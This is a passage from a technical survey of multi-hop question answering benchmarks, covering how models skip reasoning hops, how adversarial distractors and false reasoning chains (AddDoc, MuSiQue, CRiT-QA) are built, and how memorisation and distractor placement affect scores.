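A model that gives the same label every time scores zero. Without the Cold War paragraph, a model that treats the facts separately might select paragraphs on India's independence and a war that began in 1950, and label them sufficient. A model that connects the facts should label them insufficient, because the years don't match.

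To measure how well a model could still score with disconnected reasoning, the researchers trained XLNet on inputs that never contained both gold paragraphs, so it could learn the best strategy that didn't connect them. This model reached 59.8 answer F1 on ordinary HotpotQA and 40.7 on the new version, where it also had to detect how much evidence was missing. The new version therefore lowered the score achievable through disconnected reasoning by 19 points. This result is about the dataset and does not show that a model trained on the new version reasons differently about the old one.

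Trivedi and colleagues tested whether the new version was harder simply because the model has to get three things right at once. They made three copies of each question, removed a different distractor from each and required correct answers to all three. Scores barely fell. A label would also be wrong if a distractor contained the same fact as the missing gold paragraph. Human annotators found this in two of the 115 cases they checked. The researchers estimate that such errors would lower a person's exact match score by about 6 points, compared with the roughly 18 that XLNet lost.

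They also compared their method with AddDoc, Jiang and Bansal's way of writing fake paragraphs, this time requiring both the answer and the supporting sentences. A model that never had both gold paragraphs reached 47 F1 on HotpotQA with AddDoc's fakes, 36 with insufficient contexts, and 33 with both. So each method blocks some shortcuts that the other leaves open, although adding the fakes to the insufficient contexts lowered the score by only 3 points. The comparison somewhat favours the insufficient contexts, because only that version also requires correct labels.

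Recognising missing evidence does not always take two hops either. If no paragraph mentions the Cold War, a model can tell that something is missing by looking for those words. The single-paragraph XLNet labelled a context sufficient if it found more than one relevant paragraph. It still scored 44.1 F1 on the new version, down from 67.4.

*ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a simple classifier could detect such gaps using only surface features, such as word overlap with the question and text length. On questions from MuSiQue, the classifier ranked complete sets of paragraphs above sets that lacked a hop about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

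They then kept all the paragraphs but broke the chain by changing a name. In the earlier question about Sachin Warrier's employer, this would mean replacing "Tata Consultancy Services" with another company in the paragraph on its headquarters, but not in the one on Warrier. The surface classifier's success rate dropped to 57%. But a language model that only scored how probable each paragraph's wording was, one paragraph at a time, distinguished the original from the altered text in 99.7% of 2,214 HotpotQA pairs, evidently because the altered paragraphs read strangely. AddDoc's fakes also contain substituted names, so this makes it more plausible that a model trained on them could learn to recognise them without taking both hops.

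Guo and colleagues tried to reduce disconnected reasoning through training alone. Their method separately models predictions from one paragraph alone and predictions from the other paragraphs, so that these parts can capture the shortcuts. The effect on answers was small and inconsistent. BERT's probe score fell from 47.5 to 45.5 and HGN's from 47.0 to 41.1, but HGN also lost 2.4 points on the full text, and DFGN's probe score rose.

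### Asking about each hop

Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How...*, left the paragraphs unchanged and asked the models about each hop directly. One HotpotQA question asks in what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. The first sub-question asks which film this is (*End of Days*), and the second asks when the band promoted it. One model correctly answered "1999" to the full question but got the first sub-question wrong, naming *True Lies*, a film described in one of the distractors.

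They produced the sub-questions with DecompRC's method for splitting questions and took the bridge entity as the answer to the first one. Annotators then corrected the results and discarded questions that did not need two hops. The researchers tested three models on the remaining 1,000 bridge questions.

Under exact-match scoring, between 49.8% and 60.4% of the correct final answers came with at least one wrong sub-answer. But "1986 to 2013" fails exact match when the expected answer is "from 1986 to 2013", so Tang and colleagues also used a looser criterion that accepts answers with high F1. The rates calculated from their counts under this criterion are 49% for DFGN, 38% for DecompRC and 39% for CogQA.

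Looking at which sub-questions a model gets wrong is more informative. The next table, calculated from the same counts under the looser criterion, shows how often each model answered the full question correctly, depending on which sub-questions it got right.

| Model | Both sub-answers right | Only the second right | Only the first right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 90% | 84% | 50% | 41% |
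| DecompRC | 92% | 90% | 43% | 39% |
| CogQA | 90% | 75% | 29% | 30% |

When a model got the second sub-question right, getting the first one wrong made only a modest difference to whether it answered the full question correctly, and for DecompRC hardly any. A model that needed the name of the film to find the year should have failed much more often without it, so this result is consistent with models skipping the first hop. Tang and colleagues also observed that the words around the answer often closely resemble those of the second sub-question, so a model can find "1999" by looking for "Guns N' Roses".

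But a wrong sub-answer can have another cause. DFGN missed the second sub-question in about a quarter of the cases in which it answered the full question correctly. Skipping the first hop cannot explain these errors, because the second sub-question already names the film and should be easier than the full question. The models were trained on long HotpotQA questions, so short ones may have been unfamiliar. DecompRC may also split a sub-question again, so its answer may differ from the one it used internally for the full question.

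Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, found further evidence that the form of the question matters. They trained a model to give answers, mark supporting sentences and list the facts linking the question to the answer, for example "Charles of Valois, father, Philip III of France". They then tested it on sub-questions and inverted comparisons from 2WikiMultiHopQA, another dataset of multi-hop questions. Its F1 fell by 46% from the original questions to these altered ones, compared with 41% for a model trained only to give answers. The model listed the right facts for 6,450 of the altered questions but answered only 37.5% of those correctly, so having a fact available in one form evidently does not guarantee that a model can use it to answer a question.

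### Building a dataset from linked questions

Trivedi and colleagues built *MuSiQue* from single-hop questions instead of repairing HotpotQA. Two questions can form a pair if the answer to the first appears in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" has the answer Sam Nujoma, and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" has the answer Hifikepunye Pohamba. A crowd worker combined them into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The dataset has about 25,000 questions, with chains of up to four hops.

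A simple calculation shows why such a chain can still reward skipping. If a model completes each hop with probability $p$, it completes all $k$ hops with probability $p^k$ (assuming that the hops are independent). Let $r$ be the probability of answering the last question without the earlier answers. Skipping pays off whenever

$$r > p^k$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $r = 0.7$, taking both hops succeeds 64% of the time, and skipping the first succeeds 70% of the time. With four hops, taking every hop succeeds only 41% of the time, while the shortcut's success rate is still 70%. Adding hops therefore makes skipping more attractive unless $r$ is low.

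To keep $r$ low, the researchers deleted the linking name from the second question, leaving something like "Who succeeded?" They gave this question to trained models with the gold paragraph and nine distractors, and discarded the pair if the models still found the answer. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this test. The researchers also discarded pairs whose first question the models could answer without any text.

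One HotpotQA question that would have failed this filter asks which satirical novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* is best known for. Its ten paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without identifying the author as Kurt Vonnegut.

Each finished question comes with 20 paragraphs. To find distractors, the researchers joined the single-hop questions into one search query and removed the intermediate answers. Without "Sam Nujoma" in the query, the search should favour other paragraphs about presidents and successors. The researchers also searched only among paragraphs that were gold for some other single-hop question. A model that was not given the question identified the gold paragraphs with 66.4 F1 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, but scored zero when they came from this restricted pool. On HotpotQA it scored a similar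 67.6. Gold paragraphs evidently look different from ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs, perhaps because question writers prefer certain kinds of text.

The researchers also built versions of MuSiQue that lacked one of these precautions and trained models on each. The table gives F1 scores.

| Version of MuSiQue | Answers, one-paragraph model | Answers, model that reads all paragraphs | Gold paragraphs found without the question |
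|---|---|---|---|
| Final version | 32.0 | 42.3 | 0.0 |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 | 66.4 |
| No filter for skipped hops | 59.2 | 60.6 | 22.4 |
| Random division into training and test questions | 85.1 | 87.3 | 42.3 |

The researchers trained on each version, so unfamiliar distractors cannot explain the differences. The choice of distractors accounts for about 10 points of the one-paragraph model's score, and the filter for about 27. The last row shows the effect of memorisation. The same single-hop questions occur in many chains, so the researchers had to keep any that appeared in the test questions out of the training data.

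The one-paragraph model scored more than 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, while the same crowd workers scored 84.5 F1 on HotpotQA and 78.0 on MuSiQue. Flawed or generally harder questions therefore don't explain most of the model's drop. A model trained for the DiRe probe dropped about as much as the one-paragraph model, from 68.8 to 37.8.

A second version pairs every question with an unanswerable copy. To make the copy, the researchers pick one of the single-hop questions in the chain and make sure that no paragraph contains its answer. For the Namibia question, for example, they might remove every paragraph that mentions Sam Nujoma. A model gets credit only if it recognises which of the two is answerable and answers it. The one-paragraph model's F1 on the test set fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the F1 of a model that selects several paragraphs and reads them together fell from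 52.3 to 34.8. The one-paragraph model can hardly do well on this test because it cannot tell from the paragraph it selects whether another one is missing.

The filter's effectiveness depends on the models the researchers used for it. In Tao and colleagues' removal test, three current language models answered 87.4% of MuSiQue questions correctly, and they lost only 27.4% of those correct answers when one piece of evidence was removed. That loss is larger than on HotpotQA, but far smaller than one would expect if every hop were necessary. The filter removed first-hop questions that 2021 models could answer from memory, and newer models have memorized much more.

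### Filtering training questions by their evidence

Developers now filter training data in a similar way. Gao and Marttinen (2026), in *MAVEN*, train language models to collect evidence from long texts and want training questions that require several pieces of it. They use a smaller language model to measure how much a set of evidence $E$ helps to predict the correct answer to a question $Q$. If $\ell(Q, E)$ is the model's average surprise at the words of the correct answer (their negative log-probability), the value of the evidence is

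$$V(Q,E) = \frac{\ell(Q,\varnothing) - \ell(Q,E)}{\ell(Q,\varnothing) + \epsilon}$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no evidence and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They drop a question if any single piece $g_i$ of the full gold evidence $G$ provides more than 80% of the total value:

$$\max_{g_i \in G} V(Q, \{g_i\}) > 0.8\, V(Q, G)$$

For the Lomako question, suppose the surprise is 2.0 without evidence, 0.4 with both gold paragraphs and 0.5 with the bonobo paragraph alone. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the two paragraphs together have a value of 1.6/2.0 = 0.8, and the bonobo paragraph alone has a value of 1.5/2.0 = 0.75. The question is excluded because 0.75 is more than 0.64, which is 80% of 0.8.

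Gao and Marttinen applied this filter to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, among other sources. Unlike MuSiQue's own filter, it tests each piece of evidence without distractors, so it rejects the Lomako question even though a paragraph on a second renamed animal would make both hops necessary. It might even reject the Hefferline question, which already needs both hops among its original distractors, because a model that receives only the paragraph on his university has just one plausible city to choose. The filter may discard many questions that would require every hop if they had better distractors. Gao and Marttinen add distractors only to the questions that remain, including some that follow part of the right chain and then lead to a wrong conclusion. They did not train a model without the filter, so its contribution to their results is unknown.

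## Large language models and plausible false reasoning chains

Most models in the earlier experiments had trained on HotpotQA, so they could learn which cues distinguish the answer from its distractors. Large language models usually answer without such training, using a prompt that contains instructions, perhaps a few worked examples, and the question with its paragraphs. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler tested whether new distractors lower these models' scores too. The models they tested, from Llama 2 to GPT-4, are now old, but the study repeats several of the earlier tests, so its results can be compared with those for BERT and its contemporaries.

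### The older tests on Llama 2

Bhuiya and colleagues began with AddDoc, the method that copies the paragraph containing the answer and changes the names in it. They used 2,000 questions altered this way.

| Model | F1, original distractors | F1, AddDoc's fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 |

None of the three models' scores fell, whereas HotpotQA's baseline model had lost 37% of its exact match score to four such fake paragraphs. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that large language models do not depend on simple word matching in the way the fine-tuned models did. AddDoc's paragraphs are also strange, which may have helped the models. Nothing connects a fake paragraph to the rest of the text, so it offers a wrong answer without a chain of reasoning that leads to it.

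They also gave Llama-2-13B the 1,000 questions that Tang and colleagues had split into sub-questions. The model scored 42.7 F1 on the full questions, 74.3 on the first sub-questions and 69.3 on the second. In the next table, an answer counts as right if its F1 is above 0.5.

| | Full question right | Full question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both sub-answers right | 41.4% | 25% |
| At least one sub-answer wrong | 10.7% | 23% |

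About a fifth of Llama 2's correct answers came with a wrong sub-answer, compared with 38 to 49% for the older models that Tang and colleagues had tested under a similar criterion. When Llama 2 got both sub-answers right, it answered the full question correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 90% or more for the older models. Unlike Llama 2, the older models had been trained on thousands of questions of this form, which may explain some of the difference.

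Finally, Bhuiya and colleagues removed the gold paragraph that names the bridge entity. Llama-2-13B still reached 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 with the full text. That is 64% of its full-text score, the same proportion that BERT kept in Guo and colleagues' version of the test. The proportion for Llama 2 is rough because its two scores come from different numbers of questions (5,000 and 4,174). Bhuiya and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model uses shortcuts, but it could equally have guessed or remembered the answers, and they do not report its score without any text.

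### A false chain about a hockey arena

Since AddDoc had no effect, Bhuiya and colleagues developed distractors that form a separate reasoning chain leading to a wrong answer. One HotpotQA question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, a hockey team, played their home games. One gold paragraph names the arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and the other gives its seating capacity, 3,677.

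The method starts from the two sub-questions, "In which arena did the team play its home games?" and "How many people can that arena seat?" A program uses grammatical rules to find what the first question asks for, an arena, and leaves that word unchanged. It then looks for a detail to change, here "home". The language model RoBERTa suggests ten replacements, and the program keeps only those that fit the sentence but differ enough from the original. In this example it chose "playoff". If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another name of the same kind.

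GPT-4 then receives the altered first sub-question and the second sub-question, which has a blank in place of the arena's name. It makes up an answer to the first, Maple Leaf Arena, and writes a Wikipedia-style paragraph in which the team plays its playoff games there. It fills the blank with the same name and writes another paragraph, in which the arena holds 4,500 spectators.

| | Real chain | False chain |
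|---|---|---|
| Games | Home games | Playoff games |
| Arena | Androscoggin Bank Colisée | Maple Leaf Arena |
| Capacity | 3,677 seats | 4,500 spectators |

The fake paragraphs replace two of the eight distractors, so the model still reads ten paragraphs. The right answer is still 3,677 because the question is about home games.

A reader who skips the first hop now finds two hockey arenas with a stated capacity and may pick the wrong one, much as with AddDoc. But the false chain can also mislead a reader who goes from team to arena to capacity and only overlooks the word "home". An answer of 4,500 therefore doesn't show that the model relied on a single paragraph. The example is also less clear than it should be, because hockey teams play some of their playoff games at home. If the Maineiacs played their home playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, 4,500 would be a defensible answer.

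Another of their examples avoids this problem. The question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and the answer is Adam Dawes. The fake paragraphs describe another 1983 combat game, developed by Atari, and credit its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered "Adam Dawes" when given the original paragraphs and "Jonathan Fields" when given the fakes. The developer's name rules out the Atari game, but GPT-4 evidently did not check it.

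### How much the false chains cost

Bhuiya and colleagues tested four large language models on the full set of altered questions, some with two fake paragraphs and some with four. For comparison, they included Longformer, a smaller model they had trained on HotpotQA. They tested GPT-4 on only 250 questions because of the cost.

| Model | F1, original distractors | F1, with false chains | Fall in points | Share of score lost |
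|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 12.0 | 26% |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 14.5 | 21% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 19.7 | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 | 32% |
| Longformer, trained on HotpotQA | 82.1 | 62.2 | 19.9 | 24% |
| GPT-4, two fakes | 87.1 | 79.9 | 7.2 | 8% |
| GPT-4, four fakes | 91.1 | 77.0 | 14.1 | 15% |

The models that had not been trained on HotpotQA lost about as much as the one that had. A model's score can therefore fall for reasons other than having learned patterns in HotpotQA's original distractors. GPT-4 lost the smallest share of its score, but it had written the fake paragraphs and might have found them easier to recognise.

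Bhuiya and colleagues varied how the fake paragraphs fit together to find out what makes them effective. Linked fakes formed a complete false chain, as in the hockey example. Unlinked fakes came from different false chains, so one might place the team in Maple Leaf Arena while another gave the capacity of some other arena. In a third version, every fake answered only the last sub-question, so each would give an arena's capacity but not where the team played.

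| Model | Fall in F1, linked fakes | Fall in F1, unlinked fakes | Fall in F1, last-hop fakes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 15.2 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Llama-2-70B | 15.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21.1 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.8 | 25.2 | 16.1 |
| Longformer | 17.6 | 23.3 | 23.7 |

Consider what a single-paragraph reader would do. Only a paragraph with a rival to the final answer can mislead it. Two linked fakes contain one such paragraph, while two last-hop fakes contain two, so the last-hop fakes should do more damage. That is what happened to Longformer. All four large language models lost less to the last-hop fakes than to the linked ones, so a wrong answer misled them more when a chain led to it. They seem to have followed connections between paragraphs at least some of the time, and sometimes followed the wrong ones. (The questions differ between the columns, so small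 differences mean little.)

Even so, the last-hop fakes lowered their scores by 8 to 16 points. These fakes do not mention the hockey team, so a reader who had identified the right arena would have had no reason to use them. The single-paragraph shortcut remains a good explanation for the drop, but so does general confusion. Jiang and Bansal told the two apart by looking at how many wrong answers came from the fakes, which Bhuiya and colleagues do not report.

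More elaborate prompting did not solve the problem. Self-consistency, which has a model answer several times and keeps the most frequent answer, reduced Llama-2-13B's drop in score from 19.4 to 16.2 points on one part of the data. A prompt with additional instructions reduced the same drop to 17.3 points, but it increased Llama-2-70B's drop from 15.5 to 19.8 points.

### The human check

A fake paragraph might lower scores simply because it contradicts the gold paragraphs. Bhuiya and colleagues read 100 of the 547 examples where they had changed a name and found no contradictions. They also read all 132 examples where they had changed another kind of word, and discarded 13.

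They then gave 49 questions to five people with a college education. Each participant saw the relevant lines from the gold and fake paragraphs, chose among four or five answers, and said whether the sources contradicted each other. No question had more than two participants report a contradiction. Five questions had two, and the researchers found one real contradiction among those five. Contradictions can therefore explain only a small part of the drops in scores.

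The researchers also conclude that people have no difficulty with the fakes. This is harder to accept because participants averaged 70.6%, even though someone had already picked out the relevant lines for them. When the researchers pooled the five answers to each question, accuracy rose to 84.6%, and at least one person was right on 95.9% of the questions. The average was also lowered by a scoring rule that counted an answer as wrong if the participant had reported a contradiction. But no group answered the same questions without the fakes, so their effect on human accuracy is unknown.

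### Answers remembered from training

A language model may have learned the capacity of the Androscoggin Bank Colisée in training. It could then answer 3,677 without using any of the paragraphs, and a false chain about another arena might not affect its answer. Its score would stay high, which would wrongly suggest that it had combined facts from two paragraphs.

Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share $m$ of the questions and sticks to them whatever the text says. On the other questions, new distractors lower its score by $L$ points. The fall that an experimenter measures is then

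$$\text{fall} = (1-m)\,L$$

In tests by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 41% of HotpotQA questions exactly right without the paragraphs. With $L = 20$, the score drops by 20 points if a model has memorized no answers, but the same weakness would lower it by only 12 points if $m = 0.41$. A newer model can therefore look more robust than an older one just because it has memorized more of Wikipedia.

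The formula assumes that the model gives its memorized answer even when the text contradicts it. If the model instead follows the text whenever the two conflict, having memorized the answer does not keep it from being misled.

Memorized facts can also lower the score of a model that does not skip a hop. If an experimenter changes the gold paragraph so that the arena seats 2,900, a model may take both hops, find the new number and still answer 3,677 because it treats the text as mistaken.

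Memory alone probably doesn't explain why AddDoc had no effect on Llama 2, because the same memory should also have protected the model from GPT-4's false chains, which lowered its score by 12 to 15 points. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the two tests used different sets of questions.

One remedy is to discard the questions that a model can answer without all the evidence. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, tested models on the 1,000 split HotpotQA questions and MuSiQue's development set, giving them every incomplete set of gold documents for each question. They dropped a question if a model answered it from any of these sets, which left 1,312 of 3,417 questions. This filter removes both questions whose answers a model remembers and questions with a single-paragraph shortcut, so the size of the reduction does not show which kind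 is more common.

The filter kept only questions on which the models needed both documents. On the HotpotQA part of these, with all text in English, Gemma 3 27B still got at least one sub-question wrong in 12% of the cases in which it answered the full question correctly. It cannot have skipped a document in these cases, so a wrong sub-answer alongside a correct final answer does not always mean that the model took a shortcut. This makes Llama 2's rate of about 20% less suspicious than it first appears, although the two studies differ in their models and scoring.

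Meng and colleagues also measured how much each document contributed to the answer by deleting its words and observing how the probability of the right answer changed. Even when Gemma got the first sub-question wrong, the first-hop document accounted for at least a third of the total effect. Gemma had evidently used the document without being able to answer a direct question about it.

### Invented facts in CRiT-QA

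Another remedy is to change the facts so that a model cannot get the right answer from memory. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) does this with MuSiQue and also adds false reasoning chains. MuSiQue suits this because it lists the single-hop questions that make up each multi-hop question.

A language model first turns these into a chain of facts. It then replaces each answer in the chain with a fictional one and rewrites the gold paragraphs to match, leaving the question unchanged. Next, it writes one false chain for every hop, each leaving the right chain at a different point. The answers in a false chain are of the same type as the right ones, such as a person or a city.

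The next table uses made-up names to illustrate the result for the earlier question of who succeeded the first President of Namibia.

| | First fact | Second fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original chain | The first President was Sam Nujoma | Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him |
| Rewritten chain | The first President was Jonas Tarro | Mika Hendor succeeded him |
| False chain from the first hop | The first Prime Minister was Paul Veskat | Ilse Morn was his deputy |
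| False chain from the second hop | The first President was Jonas Tarro | Dag Ruhl was his deputy |

A chain that departs at hop $j$ of a question with $N$ hops needs $N-j+1$ false facts. If no two chains share a false fact, the number of distractor paragraphs is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}(N-j+1) = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

Two-hop questions have three distractors and four-hop questions have ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.89 exact match on two-hop questions and 40.74 on four-hop questions, but the lower score could come from the longer chain or from the additional distractors.

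Yun and colleagues tested two models first with only MuSiQue's gold paragraphs, then with the rewritten paragraphs, then with the rewritten paragraphs and the false chains, and finally with the question alone.

| What the model reads | Gemini 2.5 Pro, EM | Qwen2.5-7B, EM |
|---|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Rewritten gold paragraphs | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Rewritten gold paragraphs and false chains | 47.74 | 19.30 |
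| Question only | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The altered facts lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8.22 points, and the distractors lowered it by only 3.12 more. But Yun and colleagues give two different scores for this model on the complete test. The 3.12-point drop is based on a score of 47.74, while their comparison of ten models lists 44.27. The lower score is probably right, because it matches the average of the model's scores for each number of hops, weighted by how many such questions MuSiQue's development set contains. The distractors would then have lowered the score by 6.59 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the two figures agree.

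Either way, the altered facts lowered both models' scores more than the distractors did. Yun and colleagues attribute this drop to models struggling to override what they remember. Some of the original 59.08 points may also have come from memory, and the rewriting could have made some paragraphs harder to understand. They report no human check of the rewritten text, so we cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

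The score of zero without any text is expected, because a model that remembers the real history answers "Pohamba", which no longer counts as correct. This confirms that memory cannot raise a score on CRiT-QA, although memory can still lower it.

The distractors may lower scores only slightly because of how the false chains differ from the right one. According to Yun and colleagues, the false chains use different relations, such as being someone's deputy instead of succeeding him. Several paragraphs then name a politician, so a model can't guess the answer from its type alone. But perhaps only one paragraph still says that somebody succeeded somebody, and a model could find it without identifying the first President. AddDoc's copies prevent this shortcut because they keep the wording around the answer.

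Yun and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also exploit stylistic traces left by the language model that wrote the paragraphs. The same language model produced both the gold paragraphs and the distractors, so they are more alike than GPT-4's fake paragraphs and the ordinary Wikipedia text around them. But it rewrote the gold paragraphs from existing articles and generated the distractors from single facts, so the two may still differ in length or detail.

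All ten models scored lower on CRiT-QA than on MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had an exact match score of 40.25 on CRiT-QA, 54.86 on MuSiQue and 64.16 on HotpotQA. As Yun and colleagues say, these comparisons are not controlled, because the datasets differ in their questions and amount of text. The MuSiQue scores are also hard to interpret because those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-7B are identical to their scores with gold paragraphs alone, so MuSiQue's own distractors may have been absent. Only the staged test separates the effect of the false chains from that of the altered facts, and even there the false chains make the text longer as well as more misleading.

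### Relevance, number and position

Other recent experiments have varied the distractors in more limited ways. Meng and colleagues inserted extra paragraphs between the two gold documents and compared paragraphs on the topic of the first-hop document with randomly chosen ones. They tested Gemma on questions whose documents were in different languages, using only questions it had answered correctly while missing a sub-question. The related paragraphs lowered its F1 more than the random ones did. Putting the second-hop document first also lowered F1.

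Like the nature reserves in the bonobo question, such related paragraphs do not hinder a model that skips the first hop. They hurt Gemma's performance more than random text did, which is a further sign that Gemma was using the first hop, at least on questions that required it.

The number of distractors seems to matter less than whether they include a hard one. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) tested this on Natural Questions, whose questions are mostly single-hop, with texts of 128,000 tokens. Accuracy was 91.5% without hard distractors, 84.5% when they made up a tenth of the distracting text, and 77.5% when they made up all of it, so half of the loss came from the first tenth. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on four-hop MuSiQue questions stayed between 25 and 26% with 10, 20 or 30 distractors. The model already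 failed about three quarters of the questions with 10, which left less room for additional distractors to lower its accuracy.

Both results are consistent with those from single-paragraph BERT, where one distractor that scores higher than the gold paragraph is enough to produce a wrong answer. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) tested an older and smaller model, Flan-T5-XL. Adding a single distractor to the gold paragraphs cut its performance by more than 26% on MuSiQue's two-hop questions and by about 14% on three- and four-hop questions.

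Iratni and colleagues also moved the gold paragraphs to the beginning, middle or end of a set of five. This changed F1 by only about two points, from 61.3 in the middle to 63.6 at the end. Position matters more in longer texts. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, placed two gold documents among 16 distractors and divided the 18 places into three blocks of six. Within a block, the distance between the two documents hardly mattered. Moving both to another block changed exact match on MuSiQue by 8.3 points on average, and by up to 14.75 for Ministral-8B.

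Ministral-8B scored 29.71 when both documents needed for the answer were in the first block and 18.67 when both were in the middle. With one document in each, it scored 21.54, which is closer to the lower score. Zhang and colleagues call this the weakest link effect, because a model that overlooks either document cannot complete the chain.

They also told the models which two documents contained the answer, which raised scores by 4.8 to 11.5 points when those documents were in the last block. Many errors had therefore come from overlooking a document rather than from an inability to connect two facts. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the instruction also lets a model ignore the other 16 documents, which makes the task easier in another way.

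The total effect of distractors can be large. Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.45 exact match on MuSiQue with only the two gold documents and averaged 23.28 with all 18. Answering from memory is unlikely to have hidden much of this effect, because scores dropped to nearly zero when the researchers removed all the documents.

A model that loses accuracy in this way may still be able to answer the questions. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) tested four models on HotpotQA questions with the two gold paragraphs and eight distractors. An edit to the models' internal processing raised exact match by 29 percentage points for a Llama model, 34 for Mistral, 30 for Qwen and 20 for Pythia. The edit added no new facts, so the models must already have been able to answer many of the questions they missed without it. With fewer distractors, the edit sometimes had no effect or did harm.

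### Reasoning models and the newest systems

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which should give them more opportunity to check a chain. Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with this kind of thinking switched on. With 16 distractors, it scored at least as high as it did with the gold documents alone. It also resisted false instructions about where to look, but it produced about six times as much output.

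Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, report almost the opposite. They tested seven reasoning models on MuSiQue without distractors, with random documents, and with the dataset's own distractors. They used pass@k, which estimates how often at least one of several attempts is correct, so it is more lenient than a score for a single answer.

| Model | No distractors | Random documents | MuSiQue's own distractors |
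|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 lost 11 points with random documents and less than 2 more with MuSiQue's distractors, so plausible wrong answers did not cause most of its loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2 points with random documents and 50 with the dataset's distractors.

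That last figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost at most 7 points to CRiT-QA's false chains, which Yun and colleagues had written to mislead it. Qwen3-8B, a smaller relative of the last model in the table, lost nothing when given 16 of MuSiQue's distractors. Lee, Jo and colleagues also report two scores for what appears to be the same Qwen3-30B-A3B model in the same condition, 22.2 in their main results and 46.5 as the baseline for their training experiments. Differences in the prompts or the supplied text may explain the gap. Until someone repeats the test, the 50-point drop is weak evidence about how reasoning models handle multi-hop questions.

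The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published results on AddDoc, on Bhuiya and colleagues' false chains or on CRiT-QA. The closest evidence comes from a different task. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) gave models long lists of scientific papers with their references and asked, for example, whether a series of citations connects two of them. All the papers on the connecting route date from April 2026 or later, after the models' training data ends, so memory should help little. The wrong candidates belong to citation networks built the same way as the right candidate's, which removes the obvious shortcuts.

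Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 83 to 87% of these questions correctly on routes of up to 16 papers, and 59% on routes of 32. A model that treated every paper separately could not do this. Other models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, fell below 50% at eight papers. Tran and Saparov also tried filling the rest of the context with computer code, essays, books, Wikipedia passages or further citation networks. With at most 100 questions per condition, they found no reliable difference between any two kinds of filler. However, none of the filler offered a competing answer to the question, so this result provides little evidence about false chains.

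One of their additional tests does offer such an answer. In the multiple-choice version, exactly one of the listed papers is connected to the starting paper. Tran and Saparov added a "none of these" option, which was always wrong, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 68% to 14% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 72% to 15%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. With the extra option, the two weaker models wrote about half as much before answering, and they chose "none of these" in about 85 of 100 cases. Their earlier scores evidently depended on the absence of an easy wrong answer, as HotpotQA scores can.

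Higher reasoning effort did not reliably help on this task. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71% at low effort, 75% at medium and 66% at high, while GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 38% at low effort to 48% at high.

Future results on false chains may be harder to interpret because some training data, including Gao and Marttinen's, now contains such chains. A model trained on them might check every hop more carefully, or it might only have learned to recognise how a language model writes a false paragraph.

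## Designing a distractor swap and interpreting the fall

A distractor swap compares a model's scores on the same questions with the original distractors and with the new ones. The difference measures the effect of the new distractors only if nothing else changes. Even then, the score can fall for reasons other than a lost shortcut.

### Conditions for a valid swap

Jiang and Bansal required that the paragraphs they wrote keep the original answer valid, stay close to the original text, and leave no shortcut that still leads to a single answer. Simply drawing new distractors, as Min, Zhong and colleagues did, need not block any shortcut, but it must still keep the original answer valid.

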